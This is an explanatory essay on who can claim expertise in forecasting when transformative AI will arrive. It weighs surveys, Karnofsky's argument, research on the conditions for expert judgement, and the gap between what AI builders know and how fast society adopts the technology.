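# Who counts as an expert on when transformative AI arrives, and whether AI researchers are the right people to ask

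## What is a transformative AI timeline, and why ask who is an expert on it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change society as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An AI timeline is a forecast of when that, or some related level of AI, will arrive. Strictly, the forecast is a set of probabilities for different dates, but people usually shorten it to a single year. Governments, research funders and people choosing careers rely on these forecasts. No profession has recognised expertise in making them, and forecasters disagree by decades.

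The heads of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of the near future, that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, now gives even earlier dates. In November, its forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. But the median expert on a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers chose 2050 for artificial general intelligence in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The Princeton computer scientist Narayanan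 argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

People's answers also vary with where they work. In *The AI expectations gap*, a survey note from Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of the company's staff but only 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found those at universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Staff at an AI company may be better at foreseeing progress because they work with the newest systems, or they may have joined because they already believed progress would be fast. The percentages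 are consistent with both explanations, so readers need other evidence to decide whom to believe.

### What the dates are dates of

Some of the spread goes away once forecasters say which event they mean. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and asked about two events. The first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and at lower cost than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents were also told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so either event would count even if nobody had bought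 the machines.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser and more popular term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and forecasters define it in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a more exact definition. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. An AI that outperforms lawyers but costs three times as much could therefore count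 as AGI under this definition but not as HLMI, which has to be cheaper than human labour.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than by any particular ability. Sarma and colleagues recount that Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change comparable in size to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Analysts often use a more measurable threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a large share of cognitive labour.

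An engineer could consistently expect AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense, in 2033, transformative AI in 2040, and HLMI in 2045, with the full automation of labour at about the same time as HLMI. She might think that robots will lag behind software, with plumbing and nursing automated last, but that AI scientists will upend medicine and industry before robots can do a plumber's work. A colleague who thinks hospitals, courts and power grids change slowly could agree with her about every capability and still say 2060 for transformative AI. A gap of many decades between HLMI and the full automation of labour would be harder to defend, since occupations consist largely of tasks. Yet the researchers' pooled answers put the two 69 years apart, perhaps because of a framing effect, in which the wording of a question alone changes the answers.

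A forecast's label is a poor guide to what is being forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which presents a survey from 2019, also uses the initials HLMI, but there they stand for human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues wrongly describe the survey's full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the question told respondents to leave out. Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have misread the question in the same way.

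### From a working system to a changed society

Sarma and colleagues divide progress towards transformation into three stages. Capability means a system that can do the work exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment means people use it widely, in products or in their daily work. Transformation begins when AI measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. AI researchers typically forecast capability, and economists typically forecast transformation. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

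The stages can be far apart. American manufacturers began adopting electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Consumer chatbots are the usual counterexample, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

These cases involve different delays, though. A chatbot reaching a hundred million users shows how quickly finished software can be deployed to the public over the internet. The delay with electricity came later, between adoption and its economic results, and a chatbot's popularity is no evidence that this delay has shrunk. It might shrink if, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, sufficiently capable systems could help deploy themselves. Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, seriously but still doubts that it would eliminate everyone's jobs at once.

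Forecasters still disagree after their forecasts are sorted by target and by stage. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and see the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### What a median year leaves out

A full timeline is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. Grace and colleagues built theirs from three points per respondent. Half of the respondents gave the number of years within which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points (a gamma distribution, which allows for a long tail of late dates) and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse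 survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The survey's headline year is when the averaged curve crosses 50%, which may not match the middle respondent's answer, or any respondent's.

The expert panel's median date of 2050 shows how much a single year can leave out. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. (Superforecasters, people chosen for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047 on the same assumption.) Multiplying by 0.8 to remove the assumption gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is rough, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the experts' individual products, but it puts even odds in the late 2050s. A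 planner who hears only "2050" and leaves the matter to the next generation would also overlook the 20% chance of AGI within thirteen years.

Medians can make a disagreement look bigger than it is. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they differ mainly on whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives this a probability of around 20%, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that this is not a huge difference, and that the world needs a plan at either probability.

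A forecaster's most likely single year for AGI is often earlier than their median. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, later added a note to their scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late, and this long tail of late dates makes the median later.

### Scoring a forecaster

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. About seven in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known.

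The Brier score of a forecast is its squared error, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will overtake every human expert before 2029, and another gives 60%. Their squared errors will be 0.64 and 0.16 if it happens, and 0.04 and 0.36 if it doesn't. Either way, one will look much better than the other because of a single event that both called uncertain. Ranking forecasters reliably takes many such events, but transformative AI arrives only once. Sarma and colleagues make this point about experts in particular, who have no track record on AGI to check. Forecasts of smaller, nearer steps can be checked, but accuracy on those doesn't guarantee accuracy on an event without precedent.

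### Karnofsky's essay

When there is no track record to go by, people usually ask experts in the field. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky argued that forecasting when transformative AI will arrive is nobody's field. He disclosed that Open Philanthropy, where he was then co-chief executive, had produced many of the technical reports he drew on. The essay belongs to a series on the idea that this could be the most important century in human history. In it he summarises the forecasts of transformative AI, asks why no robust expert consensus supports them, and argues that people should take this idea seriously without waiting for a consensus, since a mature field might take decades to form.

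His own forecast was a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He set it beside three other sets of probabilities:

| Estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
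| Karnofsky's conclusion | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

"Biological anchors" models what it would cost to train an AI system as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when someone could be expected to pay for it. "Semi-informative priors" uses only how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, how much they have put into it, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. The table's rows do not all forecast the same event. The survey figures are for human-level machine intelligence, but the table treats everything as one event, a simplification acknowledged in a footnote.

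Karnofsky acknowledged that his forecast was close to the AI researchers'. His complaint was that he saw signs they had not thought very hard about the question, and he saw nobody else whose job it was to do so. He wrote that no expert consensus contradicted his claims, but none supported them either, as one does for action on climate change, because no field of experts is devoted to the subject, which he called a scary fact.

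He claims that no job or credential makes a person an expert on when transformative AI will arrive. In his view, the people who build AI systems have part of the picture, but forecasting is a different activity from building. He compares relying on them alone to relying on solar energy developers, or on oil companies, to forecast carbon emissions and climate change.

Karnofsky objects only to relying "exclusively" on AI researchers, a narrower objection than the comparison with oil companies may suggest. He lists a survey of them among his own evidence. To refute him, someone would have to show that other sources add nothing to what AI researchers already say, not just that the researchers know a great deal about AI.

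## Why does no job or degree mark someone as an expert on this question?

Karnofsky's main reason is that the arrival of transformative AI is really several questions, and they belong to different professions. He lists seven that went into his own forecast, along with the disciplines each one calls on:

| Question | Disciplines |
|---|---|
| Are AI capabilities getting more impressive over time? | AI, history of AI |
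| How do AI models compare with animal and human brains? | AI, neuroscience |
| How do AI capabilities compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behaviour) |
| What would it cost to train a large AI system for a difficult task, judging by past systems? | AI, curve-fitting |
| What could someone forecast from only the years, researchers and money that have gone into AI? | Philosophy, probability |
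| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
| What has hype about AI been like in the past? | History |

An AI researcher could claim some authority on the first four questions, though a neuroscientist or an ethologist could also claim some on two of them. Answering the last three doesn't require experience building AI.

The answers also depend on one another. The biological anchors model, for instance, needs an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, which an AI researcher running the model has to take from somebody else. Sarma and colleagues note that these estimates span orders of magnitude, depending on what researchers measure. If the price of computation halved every two years, a thousandfold error in the amount needed would move the forecast by about twenty years.

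Open Philanthropy dealt with this problem by sending most of its reports to specialists for review. Machine-learning researchers reviewed the biological anchors report, economists reviewed a report on explosive growth, and academics who study uncertainty or probability reviewed the semi-informative priors report. But each group judged only one report. Karnofsky weighed the reports against each other himself, and no profession was obviously qualified to check how he did it.

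Breadth can't be the whole explanation, though, because climate science also combines several disciplines and still has experts. Karnofsky gives it in a footnote as an example of an academic field that invests heavily in forecasting.

### No natural home in a university

Karnofsky suspects that the question doesn't suit an academic field. He thinks forecasting AI is more like modelling elections, trading or evaluating charities than like the academic research related to them. Political scientists study how governments and voters interact, but predicting who will win the next election is a different job, which he associates with the website FiveThirtyEight. Economists ask why recessions exist, while traders ask whether a price is about to rise or fall. Development economists study the causes of poverty, while GiveWell, a charity evaluator where he used to work, tries to find out which charity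 helps people most per dollar.

A timeline would be an awkward basis for an academic career, because it can go out of date within months and a journal's referees can't tell whether it is right. In 2021 Karnofsky saw no large, robust institution working on the question, inside or outside universities.

One weakness of his comparisons is that forecasters of transformative AI lack the kind of evidence that people in the other fields can learn from. Election modellers find out every few years how well they did, and traders find out every day. GiveWell looks for charities whose methods researchers have tested in randomised trials. Trading isn't an encouraging model anyway, since stockbroking is one of several professions in which experience seems to produce little skill.

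### When experience produces skill

Psychologists used to disagree about whether experts were any good. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the disagreement to which experts they had studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on static subjects such as physics. According to a later summary of his review in Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), astronomers, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts did well, but experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly.

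Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used this research in *How We're Predicting AI* to list ten features that help experts perform well. The left column below gives their list, and the right column applies it to transformative AI.

| Experts tend to do well when | Forecasting transformative AI |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays still | AI systems change within months |
| they judge things, not behaviour | Both: chips and algorithms, but also investors and governments |
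| they agree on what they are looking at | They use different definitions |
| the problem is fairly predictable | Trends in computing are, breakthroughs aren't |
| people expect some errors | Yes |
| the task repeats | It happens once |
| they get feedback | None on the event itself |
| they can analyse it objectively | In part |
| they can break it into parts | Yes, as Karnofsky does |
| they have decision aids, such as formulas | A few published models |

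Armstrong and Sotala thought that only the tolerance of errors clearly favoured AI forecasters, and that the lack of feedback hurt them most. They added that individuals can improve their chances of forecasting well by breaking the problem up, building a model, or practising on related questions that do get answers. No single profession covers the question because it has so many parts, but considering those parts separately should also make the forecasts better.

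Some parts of the question may still be hard to forecast. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which takes hard work and money, from insight, which takes unexpected ideas. People estimate grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but not absurdly late. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when they wrote. They observed that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem. AI researchers disagree about whether transformative AI needs more insights of this kind or only more computing power and money.

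The much-repeated claim that AI experts' predictions look just like everyone else's comes from a spreadsheet error in the same paper. Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 timeline predictions and found no difference between experts and non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, and several people were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed with Grace, but Sarma and colleagues still repeated the claim in 2026.

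When Armstrong compared the groups again, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away, against 27% of those by AI researchers generally. The data were sparse, and a difference between groups doesn't show which of them was right. But the case against experts' timelines can no longer rest on this evidence, so it has to rest on the nature of the task.

Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions go wrong, wrote a joint paper with Gary Klein, who had spent much of his showing how well firefighters use theirs. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory. People can develop it only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and they get enough practice to learn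 them.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could spot dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, because they had seen many infants and found out which ones became ill. Stock traders get plenty of practice too, but they lack reliable signs to learn from, since any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. People forecasting the arrival of transformative AI have neither the practice nor the reliable signs, because nobody has watched many societies develop it and learned what the last few years before it look like.

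Confidence isn't a reliable sign of expertise. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain of his judgments.

These conditions apply to intuition, so they matter more for a researcher who guesses a year than for one who calculates it. But the calculation needs inputs, and people often choose those by intuition. Expertise also tends to cover only some of a professional's tasks. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, an engineer could be excellent at predicting the next AI model but only average at predicting what society will do with it.

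People usually cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts as evidence that no one can make accurate long-range forecasts. In Kahneman and Klein's description, highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts of political events. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the unpredictability of the world rather than to the experts, and call the task "simply impossible". They write that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that nobody could know how.

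That goes further than the finding, because a tie between experts and newspaper readers doesn't prove that nobody can do better. Armstrong and Sotala cite the same study for traits of better forecasters, such as less theoretical rigidity. AI also depends on more than politics. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a robust signal and predictions of specific years as a weak one. Tetlock's result gives good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know how governments will react to AI in 2040, but less reason to distrust an estimate of how much computing power companies will have in 2028, though a war could upset that estimate by cutting off the supply of chips.

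People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, so these forecasts could be self-fulfilling in a milder way. Suppose someone predicts AGI by 2030, investors believe it, and their money brings it about. The forecaster would look like a good judge of the technology, even though much of their skill was in persuading investors.

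### How an outsider can recognise an expert

All of this makes expertise on timelines hard to acquire. Somebody might have it anyway, and then everyone else would need a way to tell. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), considers a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and can't judge the subject for himself. He can look at five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
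- how many other experts agree with each;
- what other experts think of their competence, including formal credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

A novice usually can't check an argument's technical premises, but can notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. This is some sign of who knows more, though Goldman warns that polished speakers can look better informed than they are.

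Agreement is worth less than it seems if the people who agree got their views from each other. Goldman shows this with a likelihood ratio. Take a hypothesis $H$, say that AGI arrives before 2035, and write $X$ and $Y$ for the events that Xenia and Yusuf each believe it. Their agreement should multiply a listener's odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

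The last fraction measures what Yusuf's view adds to Xenia's. If he copies her, he is as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right, so the fraction equals 1. Suppose the listener starts at 20%, and each forecaster is twice as likely to believe $H$ if it is true as if it is false. Xenia's view alone raises the listener's probability to 33%. Yusuf's agreement raises it further, to 50%, if he reached his view separately, but leaves it at 33% if he copied hers. The same is true of anyone else who copies her.

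This matters for AI timelines because the people who discuss them read each other's work. Karnofsky agreed with critics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular. He also wrote that he and his colleagues had picked up most, perhaps all, of their early ideas from other people.

Goldman illustrates how interests can bias experts with a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that affects a whole discipline, because an outsider who asks for a second opinion will get one with the same bias.

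Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence about whom to believe. In his example, only a specialist could say in 2000 whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. People who have seen astronomers predict earlier eclipses correctly have good reason to believe them about later ones. Transformative AI has never arrived before, so nobody has a track record of predicting when it will. Its arrival will show who was right, but too late to help anyone choose whom to believe about the date.

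This also explains why no degree marks someone as an expert on this question. Goldman argues that a novice who has verified a few experts by their results can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train and vouch for. A credential therefore depends on someone having first earned trust by being right, and nobody has yet been shown to be right about when transformative AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that the field may still lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, so examiners would struggle to agree on a syllabus. A doctorate in AI forecasting would show that its holder knew the literature, but not that they could forecast accurately.

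Reputation has the same problem. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count superior, reproducible performance as part of expertise, but note that some researchers instead identify experts by asking their peers, who may go by credentials or reputation. The two methods probably give similar lists of expert chess players, since everyone knows who wins, but for AI timelines we have only reputation to go by.

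### Five candidates

Five hypothetical people might each offer a government a date for transformative AI. They are typical cases, so a real professor or engineer could do better or worse.

| Candidate | Arguments | Agreement | Credentials | Interests | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning professor | Partly: strong on methods, weaker on economics | Fails: peers differ by decades | Partly: for AI, not forecasting | Partly: grants depend on interest in AI | Fails: papers, few forecasts |
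| Engineer at a leading lab | Partly: the best evidence is confidential | Fails: colleagues share the same data | Partly: for AI, not forecasting | Fails: salary and perhaps shares | Fails: products, few public forecasts |
| Growth economist | Partly: strong on growth, borrows the AI part | Partly: peers can check the growth model | Partly: for economics only | Passes: little direct stake | Fails: no past case of AI-driven explosive growth |
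| Superforecaster | Partly: good on probabilities, weaker on technology | Partly: close to an expert panel, perhaps from shared sources | Partly: for forecasting, not AI | Passes: gains most from being accurate | Partly: strong, but mostly on geopolitics |
| Full-time timeline modeller | Passes: publishes a model that anyone can attack | Fails: few independent models | Fails: no recognised qualification | Partly: funding depends on the topic seeming urgent | Partly: only on nearer milestones |

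The engineer does worst on Goldman's five tests, which may be unfair to her. She may know more than any of the others about what AI will do next year, but she can't publish her best evidence, so outsiders can't see her win the argument. Goldman separates being an expert from having a reputation as one, and his tests can measure only what a novice can see. Karnofsky's claim holds even if the engineer is right about everything, because no one could tell that from her job title.

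The economist, by contrast, can work out whether AI that does most human work would cause explosive growth, which Karnofsky's sources define as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. But he needs someone else to tell him when that AI will exist. If he takes the date from the engineer, their agreement on it counts as only one opinion.

The superforecaster is the only candidate with a substantial forecasting record, so she does best on Goldman's preferred test. But most of her questions were about geopolitics and were resolved within a few years. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh her forecasting skill against the professor's knowledge of AI.

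Whether the modeller is an expert depends on which of Goldman's two senses of the word we use. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence on a subject and how the leading people in the field interpret it. The modeller qualifies, probably more clearly than anyone else in the table. In the strong sense, an expert must also know many true answers to the subject's main questions. Here the main question is the date, and nobody can yet confirm that the modeller has it right. A sensible government would consult him to understand the disagreement, but would not adopt his median just because of his job.

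### Is there a field now?

Hardly anyone could have named an employer for AI forecasters when Karnofsky was writing in 2021, but now there are several. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that asks experts about AI repeatedly. Epoch AI keeps data on computing power and other trends, and the research organisation METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Metaculus, an online platform, collects forecasts from the public. The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts and explains its revisions. A job at one of these organisations is decent evidence of expertise in Goldman's weak sense, and to that extent Karnofsky's claim is out of date.

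Sarma and colleagues still called the forecasting infrastructure immature in 2026. They found that single teams or individuals typically produce the influential models, and that outside researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or vary the assumptions. The tests that track AI progress can also stop being useful soon after release, as models reach the top scores or are trained on the questions.

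Independence is another problem. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

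The claim that the field has few independent models and modellers is weaker support for this case than it looks. The two works cited for it, from 2020 and 2021, are the biological anchors report and a piece by Karnofsky, so it is partly a repetition of the views it seems to confirm. The number of forecasting organisations has also grown since then.

More money could pay for reviewers, replications and better tests, but forecasters would still have no past arrival of AGI to learn from. Some forecasters now have scores for their predictions of nearer events. Even with these scores, the field would be more like early climate projection, a comparison Sarma and colleagues offer, than like weather forecasting, where forecasters learn the next morning whether they were right.

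### If nobody is an expert, are the numbers worthless?

A harsher critic could accept everything so far and still conclude that the probabilities carry no information. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue along these lines in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They grant that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may leave it too late to act, but reply that governments have to set priorities and don't, for example, worry much about an alien invasion. They think putting a number on speculation only makes it look like evidence. They object in particular to forecasts of rare or unique events in systems that involve people as well as physics.

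Their argument is about the risk of catastrophe, and it is stronger there than for the date of transformative AI. The date depends partly on things that analysts can measure along the way, such as spending on computing power or the length of tasks that AI can complete. Similar measurements are harder to find for human extinction. But transformative AI is also a unique event that depends on people at every stage, so the objection still applies to timelines.

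Katja Grace, who leads the large surveys of AI researchers, answers a similar complaint in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods. She argues that policy already depends on guesses about the future. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is guessing at the benefits and harms, even if it never writes the guess down. When there is no trustworthy model, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. She calls the survey answers rough estimates, and says they are often better used as a reason for urgent, more careful analysis than as exact numbers to act on.

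Grace is right that nobody can avoid making a forecast. A health ministry deciding today how many radiologists to train is planning for the late 2030s, and if it ignores AI, it is in effect assuming that machines probably won't be doing the work by then. That assumption needs as much defence as its opposite, so a sceptic who calls all forecasts worthless can't treat "not for decades" as the safe default.

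But her argument shows only that policy needs guesses, not whose guesses to use. It also doesn't justify relying on precise figures. If nobody can tell whether 20% or 35% is the better forecast, a policy that makes sense at 20% and fails at 35% is a bad policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for a range of futures for a similar reason. That reduces the need for an exact probability but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide how much money to spend preparing for each possibility.

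Karnofsky answered people who would rather wait for a proper field by comparing the situation to a slow-motion version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the best available analysis points to something big that institutions aren't used to handling. He also appealed to Cunningham's Law, the internet joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. If experts have devastating counterarguments, he argued, they may not bother to reply until the idea becomes influential. Open Philanthropy had first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but its staff couldn't state the arguments clearly enough for anyone to refute them, and it commissioned the technical reports partly to fix that.

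No established field studies when transformative AI will arrive, but publishing the arguments for a forecast and paying people to criticise them is a reasonable substitute. Making the arguments influential first, so that critics take notice, is risky because a forecast that attracts critics can also attract investors, and their money may make transformative AI arrive sooner, before the critics have finished.

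## What do the builders of AI systems know about its arrival, and what do they not see?

Karnofsky's argument against relying only on builders, the people who design and train AI systems, comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The arrival of transformative AI depends on more than someone building a capable enough system.
2. What builders know better than other people is how to build.
3. Skill at building doesn't bring skill at forecasting.
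4. So builders shouldn't be the only source of forecasts.

The first two premises are enough for anyone asking when society will change. The third matters to people who care only about capability, because if it is true, even a forecast of next year's models needs to be checked against something other than a builder's judgement.

The argument also assumes that someone else knows what builders don't, which isn't obvious. If nobody understands how quickly hospitals and governments will take up AI, asking economists as well as engineers just adds another guess. Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of AI's economic impact as a weak signal, no better than predictions of a specific year. Still, an outsider who can't improve a builder's central estimate of the arrival date may notice an uncertainty the builder left out.

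### How much depends on things other than building

The first premise is close to true by definition, because transformative AI means AI that has changed society, and AI researchers usually forecast only capability. People disagree about how much the steps between capability and social change matter. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

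One of their examples is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by replacing some of the testing with computer simulation. An engineer who trains language models has no special insight into whether regulators will do this. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the three writers, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the lag between invention and use at decades where safety is critical.

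In *Dario Amodei*, an interview from early 2026, Patel asked the chief executive of Anthropic when there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can do any work a person does on a computer. Amodei's hunch was one to two years, perhaps three. He was less sure how long it would then take to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue, and said one year, two, or at a stretch five. Large companies adopt Anthropic's coding tool months later than start-ups do, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to explain it to their teams. On these figures, Amodei is at least as uncertain about adoption as about the technology.

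One of his older forecasts shows the same gap. In 2023 he told Patel that within about three years it would be hard to tell an AI from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks the forecast was right, but he had privately assumed that such a system would also automate much of white-collar work, and it hadn't.

Patel also made the best argument against the premise. An AI can read a company's entire message archive in minutes, and an employer can copy one that already works well. Hiring people is much more trouble, yet employers pay them more than $50 trillion a year. If AI could do the work, he argued, companies would adopt it quickly, so slow adoption is probably a sign that it can't. Kapoor and colleagues describe a stronger version of this view, which they call technological determinism, in which superintelligence will overcome any barrier to changing the world. They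 attribute it to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's fiercest critics. Amodei only partly fits this description, since he expects adoption to be faster than for any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

A little arithmetic shows what hangs on this. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the date of a capable system has a standard deviation of 4 years (roughly, the typical distance between the outcome and her average guess). Her uncertainty about the lag from that system to a transformed society has a standard deviation of 6 years. If the two are independent, the uncertainty about the final date is

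$$\sqrt{4^2 + 6^2} = \sqrt{52} \approx 7.2 \text{ years}$$

If a builder told her the exact capability date, she would still have 6 years of uncertainty, only about a sixth less than before.

These numbers are made up, and a determinist would choose a smaller standard deviation for the lag. If it were only 1 year, the total would be 4.1 years, and the builder's answer would remove three quarters of it. The system's arrival date and the lag may also not be independent, since cheap chips and eager investors might bring both an early system and a short lag. With the original numbers and a correlation of 0.5, the total would be 8.7 years and the builder's answer would cut it to 5.2, because learning that a system will arrive early would also be evidence of a quick roll-out. How much builders know about transformation therefore depends mostly on the length of the lag and what drives it, which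 they don't specialize in.

A small pilot study suggests that forecasters disagree most about this later stage. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI was already beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. So evidence that a lab would see first could almost end the two groups' disagreement on this question.

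It would help much less with forecasts about society. METR also asked about four extreme events, such as the world's energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. Supposing a threefold or even tenfold acceleration of AI did not close the gap. The sample of eighteen people is too small to be conclusive, and METR calls the results suggestive.

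### Professors, engineers and chief executives

Different builders of AI systems see different things. Academic specialists read published research and test released models, and they may understand better than anyone why a method fails. But they usually first see a company's new model when the public does, and they can no longer afford to repeat the experiments behind it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei says he and his colleagues first measured how AI improves with scale using models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, which an academic grant could cover. By 2025 companies were moving towards models costing billions.

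An engineer at a leading lab can use a model before its release and watch the next one train. She also sees the failures, which companies rarely publish. But she works on one part of the system and may know little about the company's finances or customers.

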